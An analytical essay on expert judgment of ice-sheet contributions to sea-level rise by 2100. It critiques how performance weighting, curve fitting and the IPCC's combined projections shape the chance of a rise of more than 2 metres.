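The text of the reanalysis gives a 4.8 percent chance that the ice sheets alone will raise the sea by more than 2 m, up from 1 percent if the processes are independent. This is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. The 95th percentile is 1.65 m, which would leave only 0.2 percent of the probability between 1.65 and 2 m. The text also gives a 1 percent chance of more than about 2.6 m. Interpolating between 1.65 and 2.6 m as before gives about a 3 percent chance of more than 2 m, which is more plausible. Even if the 4.8 percent is correct, it does not support the popular 5 percent figure, because it leaves out thermal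 expansion, glaciers and the baseline.

In the reanalysis, the combined result also depends heavily on experts 3 and 14, who have 28 and 30 percent of the weight, or 58 percent together. (The paper's discussion gives the total as 52 percent, which does not match its list of weights.) Expert 3's distribution has an average ice contribution of 79 cm by 2100, and expert 14's has 43 cm, so moving ten percentage points of weight from expert 14 to expert 3 would raise the combined average by 3.6 cm.

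The differences are larger at the upper end. Among the eight weighted experts, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets ranges from just under 1 m for expert 8 to 2.1 m for expert 12. Adding the baseline and 60 cm for the other sources gives totals of roughly 1.7 and 2.8 m. Expert 8's answers imply less than a 5 percent chance of passing 2 m even with 5 °C of warming, while expert 12's imply a chance well above 5 percent.

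## How far the experts' tail estimate can be trusted

The estimate of a roughly 10 percent chance of more than 2 m of sea-level rise with 5 °C of warming depends heavily on how much weight each expert's answers get. The Classical Model gives more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions, which improves the estimate only if those experts are also better judges of ice loss.

### Tests of performance weighting

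Researchers can seldom wait for the answers to the target questions to see which experts were right, so they use cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the weighted combination on the others. They usually compare it with equal weighting, which averages all the experts' distributions.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested 33 expert panels on subjects from air traffic control to volcanoes. Colson and Cooke weighted the experts by their performance on 80 percent of the seed questions, then compared this with equal weighting on the remaining questions, scoring each method by the product of its accuracy and informativeness. They repeated this for every possible split of the questions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good,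 the chance of 26 or more wins would be less than 1 in 1,000. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 panels with 530 experts, and performance weighting won in 42 of the panels.

Performance weighting did better overall than equal weighting because its ranges were much narrower, and so more informative, even though its average accuracy score on the test questions was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54). For most purposes, the narrower ranges justify the small loss of accuracy. The advantage is less clear for someone worried about a rise of more than 2 m, because the probability that falls outside the narrower range may be the part that matters.

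The decision analyst Robert Clemen, an early critic, questioned in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest on every question, and whether the method works outside the seed questions that set the weights. To test the second point, Clemen removed one seed question at a time and predicted it with weights based on the others. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 panels, but a result that good would happen by luck about one time in five.

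Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing single questions is biased against performance weighting, and Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. Suppose that one expert puts the chance of heads at 80 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight and the combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined chance of tails becomes

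0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%

and the method then loses points because the missing toss was a tail. The same thing happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head.

Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. The chance of 20 or more wins by luck is about 0.5 percent (Cooke gives 0.12 percent, which is the chance of 21 or more). Clemen's doubts were reasonable when the evidence was 14 panels, but the later tests address them fairly well for the average panel.

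The general evidence for performance weighting doesn't settle whether it works for ice sheets. The 2012 ice-sheet panel was one of the seven in which performance weighting scored lower than equal weighting, in its case by 12 percent. For the 2018 panel, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. The published weights are steadier because the fixed cutoff of 0.01 keeps eight experts in the combination. Still, Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general and cannot validate one particular set of weights.

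### How the weights change the chance of 2 metres

The supplement by Bamber and colleagues makes it possible to see what the weights did in 2018. With 5 °C of warming and without the baseline, the ice sheets' average contribution by 2100 is 59 cm with the published weights and 63 cm if the eight weighted experts count equally. If all 20 experts count equally, it is 86 cm. The twelve experts without weight must therefore have expected, on average,

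(20 × 86 − 8 × 63) / 12 = 101 cm

This is 60 percent more than the other eight expected. The weighting thus lowered the estimate considerably by leaving out some of the experts. How the weight is divided among the remaining eight hardly matters, since counting them equally raises the 95th percentile only from 170 to 179 cm.

For sea level to rise 2 m in total, the ice sheets would have to add about 132 cm beyond the baseline. Bamber and colleagues also give results that treat accumulation, runoff and discharge as independent. In these results, weighting all 20 experts equally gives a median of 81 cm and a 95th percentile of 177 cm, so the chance of passing 132 cm is between 15 and 20 percent. Counting only the two best-scoring experts gives a 95th percentile of 130 cm, so the chance is just under 5 percent.

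There were good reasons to discount the twelve experts, because their stated percentiles fitted the seed questions very badly. Their accuracy scores ranged from 1 in 250 down to about 1 in 70 million. But a poor score doesn't show that an expert's estimate of ice loss is too high, since someone who is overconfident about everything could be wrong about 2100 in either direction. The choice of weights alone could therefore make the 10 percent estimate too high or too low by a factor of two.

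Bamber and colleagues checked the robustness of the experts' combined estimate by dropping one expert or one seed question at a time. The combination's accuracy score was 0.63 with everything included. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.63 when they dropped an expert and from 0.29 to 0.66 when they dropped a question. These results are reassuring about the combination's performance on the seed questions, but they are a weaker check on the upper tail for 2100, which the accuracy score does not measure.

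### The dispute over the 2012 elicitation

In their 2012 elicitation, published in 2013, Bamber and Aspinall asked experts how fast each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100, but their main result was the total rise between 2010 and 2100, with a 95th percentile of 84 cm. *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (de Vries and van de Wal, 2015) pointed out that converting the rates into a total required assumptions that did not come from the experts. Bamber and Aspinall had to choose a type of curve for each ice sheet, decide how the ice sheets were correlated, and assume that the rate would increase linearly.

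The choice of curve mattered most. Bamber and Aspinall used a shifted lognormal distribution,

Y = τ + e^X

where X follows a bell curve and τ is the lowest possible value of Y. If P05, P50 and P95 are the three percentiles, the curve passes through all of them only if

τ = (P05 × P95 − P50²) / (P05 + P95 − 2 × P50)

For West Antarctica the weighted percentiles were 0.19, 1.56 and 16.94 mm a year, which gives a value of 0.06 for τ, the parameter that describes the lowest possible outcome. The fitted curve then has a 99th percentile of about 47 mm a year, nearly three times the 95th, although nobody had asked the experts about outcomes that extreme. When de Vries and van de Wal fitted all three ice sheets exactly, the 95th percentile of the total rose from 84 to 117 cm. When they set τ to −3 for each ice sheet, it fell to 70 cm, so changing the lowest possible outcome moved the top of the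 range by almost half a metre.

Their other complaint was that the published result hid how much the experts disagreed, especially about high outcomes in Antarctica. They proposed a method that counts all experts equally. For each ice sheet, it fits separate smooth curves to the spread of the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles. A computer then draws one value from each curve, builds a distribution from the three, and repeats this 10,000 times. Across the draws, the 95th percentile of the total had a median of 53 cm, and the middle half of its values ran from 38 to 77 cm.

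Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied in 2016. They corrected de Vries and van de Wal's statement that the weights reflected the experts' ratings of their own expertise; the weights came from seed questions. They also argued that the new method amounts to averaging percentiles, which leads to overconfidence.

The algebra in the reply assumes that the fit gives a single number for each percentile. But De Vries and van de Wal fitted a curve that varies from expert to expert, so their method keeps the disagreement, as the range of 38 to 77 cm shows. Their headline figure still has much the same flaw, because it describes a typical expert's 95th percentile rather than a level with a 5 percent chance of being too low when any of the experts might be right. In a quarter of their draws, the 95th percentile was above 77 cm.

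A later calculation supports the reply on this point. Before the 2018 workshops, Bamber and colleagues sent the experts results from a follow-up to the 2012 exercise, in which nine experts considered 3 °C of warming. Averaging the nine experts' probability densities with equal weights gave a higher 95th percentile (112 cm) than using performance weights (72 cm). So the low figure of 53 cm is probably due more to how de Vries and van de Wal combined the answers than to their decision to drop the weights.

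The critics have the stronger argument about the lognormal curve. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that their software fits the curve without the user choosing τ. But the software then sets τ itself, and the reply doesn't explain why the software's result was 33 cm below the exact fit. The 2018 exercise avoided part of the problem by asking the experts for total contributions instead of rates, asking them about dependence, and not using lognormal curves.

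### What sixteen seed questions reveal about the tail

If a well-calibrated expert answers 16 seed questions, on average 1.6 of the true values will fall outside the expert's 5th to 95th percentile range, and 0.8 will fall above the 95th percentile. These are too few to judge how well anyone estimates extremes.

Suppose an expert's 95th percentiles are too low, so that the true value exceeds them 10 percent of the time instead of 5. In 16 questions, this expert would have a 51 percent chance of seeing that happen no more than once, compared with 81 percent for an accurate expert. Telling the two apart fairly reliably would take about 150 questions. If the sea-level estimate has the same error, the chance of a very high sea could be double the 5 percent estimated.

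Each pattern of hits and misses produces its own accuracy score, so the published scores show how the weighted experts did. Expert 14, who has 30 percent of the weight, scored 0.399. Only one pattern across the 16 questions gives that score: two true values below the expert's 5th percentile, two above the 95th, and six in each of the two bins between them. Four misses are more than twice the expected number, though an accurate expert would have at least four about 7 percent of the time. Expert 3 scored 0.517, which implies a single miss. Expert 24 scored 0.036, which corresponds to six misses, three of them above the 95th percentile, and still passes the cutoff.

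The seed questions excluded people with badly miscalibrated ranges, but they cannot show whether the upper percentiles of an expert who passed are right or moderately too low.

### From measurable questions to 2100

The seed questions also had answers that someone could look up. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* raises doubts about whether this kind of calibration is enough for events that nobody has observed and that depend on poorly understood processes. It adds that experts tend to be overconfident even about physical constants, such as the speed of light and the mass of the electron.

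Cooke and colleagues have strong evidence that skill at stating uncertainty is at least a lasting trait. For each of their 49 panels, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members, and repeated this 1,000 times. If good scores were just luck, the real panel's average accuracy score should exceed 95 percent of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 cases. It did so in 20. They estimate, however, that luck alone may explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of panels.

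The differences are also large. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the supplement to the same study, only 140 of the 530 experts would pass a test of accuracy at the 5 percent level, so it is hard to defend taking every expert's probabilities at face value.

The shuffling shows that skill carries over from one seed question to another, but applying it to 2100 is a much larger step. A glaciologist may know how far to trust recent snowfall measurements yet have no special insight into whether an ice shelf will break up in 2070. Bamber and colleagues point to the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, where experts gave consistent assessments in more than 70 elicitations over 14 years. But experts forecasting an active volcano soon learn which forecasts were wrong, while those judging the ice sheets in 2100 get no such feedback. The case that the weighted experts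 are better judges of the distant future than their colleagues rests on analogy, though there is no evidence that they are worse.

### Beyond the elicited percentiles

The experts gave no percentile above the 95th for any process, so the analysts' rule sets the shape of the distribution from there up to a ceiling somewhat above the panel's highest answer. The calculation assigns zero probability to anything above that ceiling. Bamber and colleagues note that the margin between the highest answer and the ceiling is adjustable. In the questionnaire, the experts were also asked to describe any outcomes above their 95th percentiles that deserved attention, but the rule uses only the numbers.

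The rule has a limited effect on the chance of more than 2 m. The combined 95th percentile for 5 °C is 2.38 m, so 2 m lies within the range that the elicited percentiles largely determine. The rule matters most for experts who thought 2 m very unlikely. Expert 8's answers imply a 95th percentile of about 1.7 m, so this expert's chance of more than 2 m could be close to 0 or close to 5 percent, depending on the curve's shape above 1.7 m. Expert 8 has 11 percent of the weight, so this can add at most 0.11 × 5%, or about 0.6 percentage points, to the combined estimate.

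The numbers further out in the tail deserve much less trust. The 99th percentile of 3.29 m depends on the ceilings and on how often several processes approach them together. Bamber and colleagues showed the experts an example in which ten quantities are added. If the quantities tend to reach their extremes together and the analyst ignores this, a total with a 1 in 1,000 chance appears to have one of about 1 in 800 billion. The 2018 analysis did account for this tail dependence, but only on the coarse scale the experts used.

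### What the experts had all read

Averaging many people's estimates removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they share. The seed questions would not expose a shared error about something that has never happened. The experts in 2018 all worked in one small field and knew the same simulations, including those of collapsing ice cliffs, whose results DeConto and colleagues later revised sharply downwards. The similar totals from the two workshops are therefore weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be.

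Bamber and colleagues can reply that the panel discounted the 2016 simulations with ice-cliff failure, since its estimates for Antarctica were well below their results. But even an expert who gave those simulations only a one-in-five chance of being right would have raised a 95th-percentile estimate because of them.

If the later work on cliffs led the experts to lower their upper estimates by 20 cm, the chance of more than 2 m would fall from 10 to about 7 percent, because in this part of the distribution the chance shrinks by about 1.9 percent with each additional centimetre. The 20 cm is only an illustration, and some of the newer evidence points to a higher rise. For example, recent results on seawater beneath Thwaites, which the experts could not have known in 2018, raise that glacier's projected contribution.

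### A larger survey and a simple model

A much larger group of experts than the 2018 panel gave lower estimates. In *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300 from an expert survey*, Horton, Khan and colleagues (2020) asked 106 experts about total sea-level rise. For very high emissions (RCP8.5), the experts' likely range for 2100 was 0.63 to 1.32 m. The 2018 panel's 17th to 83rd percentile range for 5 °C of warming is 0.79 to 1.74 m, which is 16 cm higher at the bottom and 42 cm higher at the top.

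The survey repeated one from 2014, whose design de Vries and van de Wal describe. Its organisers invited anyone who had published more than six papers on sea level, and every respondent counted equally. Such a survey represents the field better than 20 people can, but it has no seed questions, and many of its respondents are not ice-sheet specialists. Since three-quarters of experts in the tested panels stated their uncertainty badly, a survey that did not test its respondents is weak evidence about a 95th percentile. It is better evidence about the middle of the distribution, where it suggests that the 2018 panel's estimates were on the high side.

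Fuller, Wong and Keller (2017), in *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet*, tried to combine expert judgment with physics. Probabilistic inversion searches for the settings that make a model's projections match what experts expect. They used the simple Antarctic model of Ruckert and colleagues with an extra process, in which rapid disintegration of the ice starts once the temperature passes a threshold and continues at a fixed rate.

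For their expert assessment, Fuller and colleagues used the range of 13 to 62 cm for Antarctica implied by the 2008 study by Pfeffer and others. The range came without probabilities, so Fuller's team tried three interpretations of it. They then added data on past warm periods and recent ice loss. The table gives Antarctica's contribution by 2100 under very high emissions.

| Information used | Mean, cm | 5th–95th percentiles, cm |
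|---|---|---|
| Data only | 29 | 3–75 |
| Data and experts, all values in the range equally likely | 37 | 15–58 |
| Data and experts, bell curve | 38 | 15–55 |
| Data and experts, lopsided curve | 33 | 18–49 |

Adding the expert range lowered the 95th percentile by 17 to 26 cm. This reduction comes from treating 62 cm as the highest, or nearly the highest, possible value, so it isn't independent support for a thinner tail. Once the expert range was included, the data barely changed the projections. The 9 cm spread between the three interpretations comes entirely from different readings of the same two numbers.

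Fuller and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of the method, and they use only one assessment, which predates the research on cliff collapse. A similar calculation with the 2018 answers would be more useful. It could show what threshold temperature and rate of collapse would be needed to reach the experts' 95th percentiles, and glaciologists could then judge whether those values are physically reasonable.

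### Why the upper end rose after 2012

The experts' 95th percentile rose from 84 cm in 2012 to about 120 cm in 2018, but part of that rise could come from the analysis. De Vries and van de Wal's exact fit to the 2012 answers gives 117 cm, which would leave almost no rise.

The follow-up with nine experts allows a fairer comparison, because its analysts also asked about tail dependence and did not start from rates. For 3 °C of warming, its median was 29 cm and its 95th percentile was 79 cm. Interpolating the 2018 results to 3 °C gives about 26 and 105 cm. The follow-up gave weight to only two experts, but using the best-scoring weights of the 2018 American group lowers the 105 cm only to 102 cm. The upper end therefore probably rose by around a third between the follow-up and the 2018 study, while the median stayed about the same.

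Research on ice-cliff instability is a likely reason. In the survey by Horton and colleagues, experts linked their higher upper estimates to recent studies of it in their written comments. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections* uses the term "negative learning" for the way sea-level assessments have diverged as research advanced. The term is a little unfair, because the older ranges may have been too narrow. Models in use before 2012 left out processes that could matter, and experts who relied on them had less reason to consider very large ice losses.

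If research on ice cliffs widened the experts' range, later revisions to that research might narrow it again. The 2024 reanalysis by Kurowicka and colleagues cannot show whether they have, because it reused the experts' answers from 2018. Finding out would require a new panel whose members had seen both the cliff simulations that gave lower estimates and the newer evidence of faster melting at the grounding line.

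## How the kinds of evidence are combined, and what each says about 2 metres

Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs one range for future sea level, but models, simulations of ice collapse and expert judgment each give a different one. Several groups of scientists have therefore combined the evidence. Their high-end figures for sea-level rise by 2100 run from 1.3 to 2.3 m under very high emissions or 5 °C of warming. The figures differ partly because of disagreement about ice and partly because the groups defined "high-end" differently.

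### The IPCC's probability box

A probability box gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each outcome. It is useful when several methods are defensible and nobody can justify relying on just one. The IPCC built one in 2021 for its low-confidence projections, using four calculations of total sea-level rise that differ mainly in how they treat land ice. Two of the calculations use the ice-sheet models behind the medium-confidence projections. A third takes Antarctica's contribution from the 2021 simulations by DeConto and colleagues, in which ice cliffs can collapse. The fourth takes the contributions of both ice sheets from the experts' 2018 estimates, using their 2 °C warming scenario for SSP1-2.6 and their 5 °C scenario for SSP5-8.5.

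If W₁(p) to W₄(p) are the sea levels that the four calculations give at percentile p, the edges of the box are

L(p) = min{W₁(p), W₂(p), W₃(p), W₄(p)}

U(p) = max{W₁(p), W₂(p), W₃(p), W₄(p)}

The IPCC took the 17th percentile of its published range from the lower edge and the 83rd from the upper edge. For SSP5-8.5 in 2100, this gives 0.6 to 1.6 m above the 1995–2014 average. The 5th and 95th percentiles, chosen the same way, are 0.5 and 2.3 m.

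The box also gives a range of probabilities for any particular height. Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise*, calculated that the chance of more than 1 m by 2100 is between 2 and 51 percent under SSP5-8.5, depending on the method, and between 0 and 7 percent under SSP1-2.6. For 2 m, the upper bound follows from the 83rd and 95th percentiles. If the chance falls by the same proportion with each extra centimetre, it is

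17% × (5/17)^((2.0 − 1.6)/(2.3 − 1.6)) = 8%

The lower bound on the chance of more than 2 m is practically zero, because the medium-confidence models almost never produce that much rise. The IPCC's projections for very high emissions are therefore compatible with any chance from about 0 to 8 percent.

The next table lists the contributions and totals for SSP5-8.5 in 2100 to show where the high values come from. Values are in metres, with the 17th to 83rd percentile range in brackets.

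| Evidence on the ice sheets | Greenland | Antarctica | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-confidence models | 0.13 (0.09–0.18) | 0.12 (0.03–0.34) | 0.8 (0.6–1.0) |
| Simulations with cliff failure | 0.13 (0.09–0.18) | 0.34 (0.19–0.53) | 1.0 (0.8–1.2) |
| 2018 experts | 0.23 (0.10–0.59) | 0.21 (0.02–0.56) | 1.0 (0.7–1.6) |

The 1.6 m at the top of the IPCC's range for 2100 comes only from the row based on the experts' estimate. In the row that includes cliff failure, the 83rd percentile of the total is 1.2 m. The upper values for Antarctica are nearly the same in both rows, but the experts' 83rd percentile for Greenland is 41 cm higher. The top of the range therefore reflects uncertainty about Greenland at least as much as the possible collapse of Antarctic cliffs. It also isn't independent support for the experts' estimate, because it is largely that estimate with the IPCC's figures for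 the other sources added.

By 2150 the order has reversed. The 83rd percentile is then 4.8 m with cliff failure and 2.9 m with the experts' answers.

### What "approaching 2 m" refers to

In its summary for policymakers, the IPCC wrote that a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100" could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and it gave 5 m for 2150. It assigned the statement low confidence and did not specify a percentile. The 83rd percentile for 2150 is 4.8 m, so the wording seems to describe 83rd percentiles. "Approaching 2 m" would then be a rounded description of 1.6 m, the 83rd percentile for 2100. The same projection is about 1.76 m when measured from 1900, as in the summary's chart of sea level.

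The phrase therefore does not describe a maximum or a level with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded. The 95th percentile in the IPCC's underlying chapter is 2.3 m, which is above 2 m on either baseline.

The IPCC offered a storyline rather than a probability, giving a physically consistent account of how very high sea-level rise could happen. In this storyline, strong warming breaks up the ice shelves of Thwaites and Pine Island earlier than models project, and the glaciers behind them begin a runaway retreat. In Greenland, persistent high-pressure weather brings more summers of extreme melting, while algae and meltwater darken the ice. The same warming drives all these processes, so they are likely to occur together. The rise could be very high if one or two of them reached the top of their plausible range, or if several were moderately worse than expected.

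The IPCC also argued that the main uncertainty is when the sea will reach such heights. Under SSP5-8.5, the medium-confidence processes would probably raise it past 2 m between about 2160 and 2300. In the low-confidence projections, the 17th percentile for the date it passes 2 m is about 2110, and the 5th is about 2090.

### A weighted fusion

Some calculations need a single distribution, which a probability box does not provide, so Grandey and colleagues merged the IPCC's four projections into one. They assumed that the medium-confidence models are the best guide to the middle of the distribution but understate its width, and that the low-confidence projections are more informative about the extremes.

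Let M(p) be the average of the two medium-confidence projections at percentile p. Let B(p) be the outer edge of the probability box, which is U(p) above the median and L(p) below it. The fusion is

F(p) = w(p) × M(p) + (1 − w(p)) × B(p)

Between the 17th and 83rd percentiles the weight w is 1, so only the models count. Above the 83rd it falls steadily as

w(p) = (1 − p) / 0.17

and it falls in the same way below the 17th. At the 95th percentile, w is 0.05/0.17, or 29 percent, which leaves 71 percent for the outer edge. That edge is at 2.3 m, so it supplies about 1.6 m of the fusion's 95th percentile of 1.9 m.

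Under SSP5-8.5, which assumes very high emissions, the median is 0.8 m, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.5 to 1.9 m, and the chance of more than 1 m is 16 percent. Under SSP1-2.6, the median is 0.4 m, the range is 0.3 to 1.0 m, and the chance of more than 1 m is 4 percent. Grandey and colleagues give no figure for 2 m, but the 95th percentile of 1.9 m implies a chance of slightly under 5 percent under SSP5-8.5. This is close to the popular figure of 5 percent, but it results from combining the experts' roughly 10 percent with model projections in which the chance is almost zero.

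The result depends on the shape of the weighting function. Grandey and colleagues considered a simpler triangular function, in which the models' weight starts to fall at the median, but chose the flat-topped one to stay consistent with the IPCC's likely range. The triangular function would give the models a weight of only 10 percent at the 95th percentile and raise that percentile to about 2.2 m. The chance of more than 2 m would be 6 or 7 percent.

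Using the experts only for the extremes is harder to defend. The version of the IPCC's projections based on their answers gives about an even chance of more than 1 m, but this has little effect on the fusion's estimate of 16 percent. The seed questions in 2018 tested the middle of the experts' ranges better than the tails, so the case for the fusion has to rest on the models. The models' central projections have matched observations so far, and the models are known to omit processes that could make the rise much larger.

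Grandey and colleagues also averaged percentiles, a method that can hide disagreement when it combines individual experts. That is less of a problem here, because the outer edge keeps the highest projection at each percentile. Averaging the probabilities of more than 2 m instead, with equal weight on the models and the experts' version, gives about 4 percent, close to the fusion's result.

### An estimate argued from physics

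The third approach does without percentiles for the total. van de Wal, Nicholls and colleagues (2022), in *A High-End Estimate of Sea Level Rise for Practitioners*, built on a workshop of about 25 scientists and 10 people who use sea-level projections in their work. They required an understood physical process behind each component, a way to turn it into a quantity of sea-level rise, and a reason to think that the result lay in the upper tail. Their values for 2100, in metres above the 1995–2014 average, are:

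| Component | 2 °C | 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Glaciers | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Greenland | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Antarctica | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Water stored on land | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total if all are high together | 0.86 | 1.55 |
| Total if they are independent | 0.72 | 1.27 |

For glaciers, the value is two standard deviations above the average of the model results. For Greenland at 5 °C, it is about twice the upper end of the ISMIP6 simulations (9.6 + 5.2 cm), to allow for changes in atmospheric circulation that the climate models fail to reproduce. For Antarctica, van de Wal and colleagues took the upper range of several modelling studies. They left out the 2016 simulations by DeConto and Pollard, in which the ice shelves broke up too early, probably because surface melting was overestimated. Van de Wal and colleagues expect the largest shelves to break up eventually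 in a 5 °C world, but too late to add much to sea level before 2100.

The two totals reflect opposite assumptions about dependence. If every component is high at once, the values simply add up to 1.55 m. If the components are independent, the calculation starts from the sum of the IPCC's medians and combines the amounts by which each high value exceeds its median:

0.76 + √(0.06² + 0.09² + 0.16² + 0.47² + 0.01²) = 1.27 m

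Neither extreme is realistic, and van de Wal and colleagues suggest that planners who want one number could use the average, about 1.4 m. Their value for thermal expansion looks slightly low. They describe it as two standard deviations above the mean, but it equals the top of the IPCC's likely range, which is only about one standard deviation above it. Correcting this would add about 6 cm to the higher total.

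Van de Wal and colleagues' estimate is below 2 m, whereas the IPCC would not rule out 2 m. They suspect that the 2016 cliff simulations influenced the experts on whom the IPCC relied. That influence doesn't explain the gap at the experts' 83rd percentile, where the Antarctic figures are almost equal (0.59 m in van de Wal and colleagues' estimate and 0.56 m in the IPCC's projections) and the Greenland figures differ by a factor of two. It may better explain the gap at higher percentiles, since the experts' 95th percentile for West Antarctica alone is 0.93 m.

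The 1.6 m is not an upper limit either. Van de Wal and colleagues acknowledge that models which limit cliff collapse to speeds seen in Greenland could be too conservative, that it is very uncertain when the ice shelves will fail, and that most models still fail to reproduce the high sea levels of past warm periods. They describe their estimate as an unlikely outcome in the tail of the distribution and decline to assign it a probability.

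### Comparing the high-end figures

The 2 m figure is older than these combinations. In 2008 Pfeffer and others worked out how fast glaciers would have to flow to deliver various amounts of ice to the sea. They concluded that a rise of about 2 m by 2100 was physically possible only if every source quickly accelerated to an extreme limit, and that about 0.8 m was more plausible.

In 2017, Kopp and colleagues replaced an earlier estimate for Antarctica with DeConto and Pollard's simulations of collapsing ice cliffs. This raised the median total sea-level rise for very high emissions from 0.79 to 1.46 m, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.93 to 2.43 m. The simulations covered only a few parameter values, which artificially cut off the tails of the distribution.

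| Source | Measured from | Condition | High-end figure for 2100, m | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 elicitation | 2000 | 5 °C in 2100 | 2.38 | 95th percentile of the weighted experts |
| IPCC, low confidence | 1995–2014 | SSP5-8.5 | 1.6 and 2.3 | Highest 83rd and 95th percentiles of four projections; no assessed likelihood |
| Grandey and colleagues | 1995–2014 | SSP5-8.5 | 1.9 | 95th percentile, given their weighting |
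| van de Wal and colleagues | 1995–2014 | 5 °C in 2100 | 1.3–1.6 | Physically argued high end; no percentile |
| Pfeffer and others, 2008 | Late 2000s | None stated | 2.0 | Limit of plausible glacier speeds; no probability |
| Kopp and colleagues, 2017 | 2000 | RCP8.5 | 2.43 | 95th percentile of simulations; not a probability |

The baselines differ too little to affect the comparison. The warming conditions matter a little more, because the 2018 experts assumed 5 °C of warming, while SSP5-8.5 has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching that by 2100.

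The six results in the table share some of their evidence, so they are not six separate confirmations that the upper limit is near 2 m. The experts' 2018 answers are also used in the IPCC's figures and in the fusion. The experts knew the 2016 cliff simulations that determine Kopp and colleagues' result, so the near match between 2.38 and 2.43 m is weak evidence for either. The two also differ in composition, because the simulations' high values come from Antarctica while the experts' high values include a large contribution from Greenland. Van de Wal and colleagues' figure is the most independent of the elicitation, and it is the lowest.

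### From conditional chances to an overall one

Every probability so far assumes a particular amount of warming or emissions. The overall chance weights each of them by how likely that level of warming, T, is:

P(more than 2 m) = Σ P(T) × P(more than 2 m, given T)

The elicitation gives only two values for the second factor. Bamber and colleagues put the chance at about 10 percent for 5 °C, and their percentiles for 2 °C imply less than 1 percent, or around 0.2 percent by extrapolation. Warming in 2100 will most likely fall between these temperatures. A lognormal curve fitted to Hausfather's results for a continuation of 2025 policies gives about a 20 percent chance of warming below 2.5 °C, 65 percent of 2.5 to 3.5 °C, 14 percent of 3.5 to 4.5 °C, and 1 percent of more than 4.5 °C.

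The table treats these four bands as 2, 3, 4 and 5 °C and fills the gap between the elicited values in different ways.

| How the chance of more than 2 m changes with warming | 2 °C | 3 °C | 4 °C | 5 °C | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its 2 °C value until 5 °C | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Multiplies by the same factor with each degree | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Follows percentiles interpolated between 2 and 5 °C | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5% | 10% | 2.0% |
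| Rises in a straight line | 0.2% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 10% | 3.3% |

The overall chance varies by a factor of eleven across the four rows, though all use the same expert estimates and the same odds of warming. In the last three rows, warming of 3 and 4 °C accounts for most of the total, and warming of 5 °C adds only 0.1 percentage points. In Hausfather's High scenario, where governments roll back climate policy, the overall chance would range from 0.6 to 4.6 percent.

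The straight line is probably too pessimistic. In DeConto and colleagues' simulations of a 3 °C world, the 90th percentile for Antarctica's contribution is only 33 cm, far less than a 2 m rise would need. But in about a tenth of those simulations, West Antarctica starts to retreat abruptly. This suggests a threshold near that temperature, which a smooth interpolation would miss. The IPCC describes projections above 3 °C as deeply uncertain. Van de Wal and colleagues offer no estimate for intermediate warming because they cannot tell whether the large ice shelves would survive it.

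An overall chance of 1 or 2 percent is therefore a reasonable reading of the 2018 answers under current policies, but all the doubts about those answers apply to it too. Halving the chances the experts gave, as the fusion roughly does for very high emissions, would halve the total. Giving every expert equal weight, including those who scored poorly on the seed questions, could raise it by half or more. Even a good panel on 5 °C of warming can't settle the overall chance, because 3 °C of warming contributes more to it and the 2018 organisers did not ask about 3 °C.

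Horton and Grandey, two of the scientists behind the fusion projection, wrote for general readers that it is necessary to prepare for more than a metre of rise by 2100 because the world will probably pass 2 °C of warming. One metre is the fusion's 95th percentile for about 2 °C, so their advice is a precaution against an unlikely outcome, not a forecast.

### Whether the tail should carry a probability

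In their 2024 reanalysis, Kurowicka, Cooke and colleagues argue that there is a sound basis for estimating the probability of extreme sea-level rise, and that the scale of the risk to society makes better estimates imperative. Grandey and colleagues also see a need for such estimates, because they think the lack of a very likely range from the IPCC undermines planning for projects that can tolerate little uncertainty.

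The IPCC declined because scientists understand too little about how quickly some ice-sheet processes work. It was concerned that the experts in the elicitation may have included processes that nobody can yet quantify with confidence, and that nobody had examined their reasoning in detail. Van de Wal and colleagues share the second concern. They add that exact percentiles can mislead planners by suggesting that scientists understand the physics better than they do.

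The first reservation is less serious than the objection about hidden reasoning. Experts were consulted because some processes are poorly understood, and leaving those processes out of a projection amounts to assuming that they will add nothing. As for the hidden reasoning, Bamber and colleagues have since published the experts' rankings of what drives each process, but the rankings don't show why someone chose 90 cm for a 95th percentile instead of 60.

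The IPCC's compromise can be misread. The IPCC published an 83rd and a 95th percentile without calling them likelihoods, but a reader who sees a 95th percentile of 2.3 m will naturally infer a 5 percent chance of exceeding it. Grandey and colleagues warn of this misreading. Some planners make the opposite mistake and assume that the likely range covers all the major uncertainties, and so give 2 m no chance.

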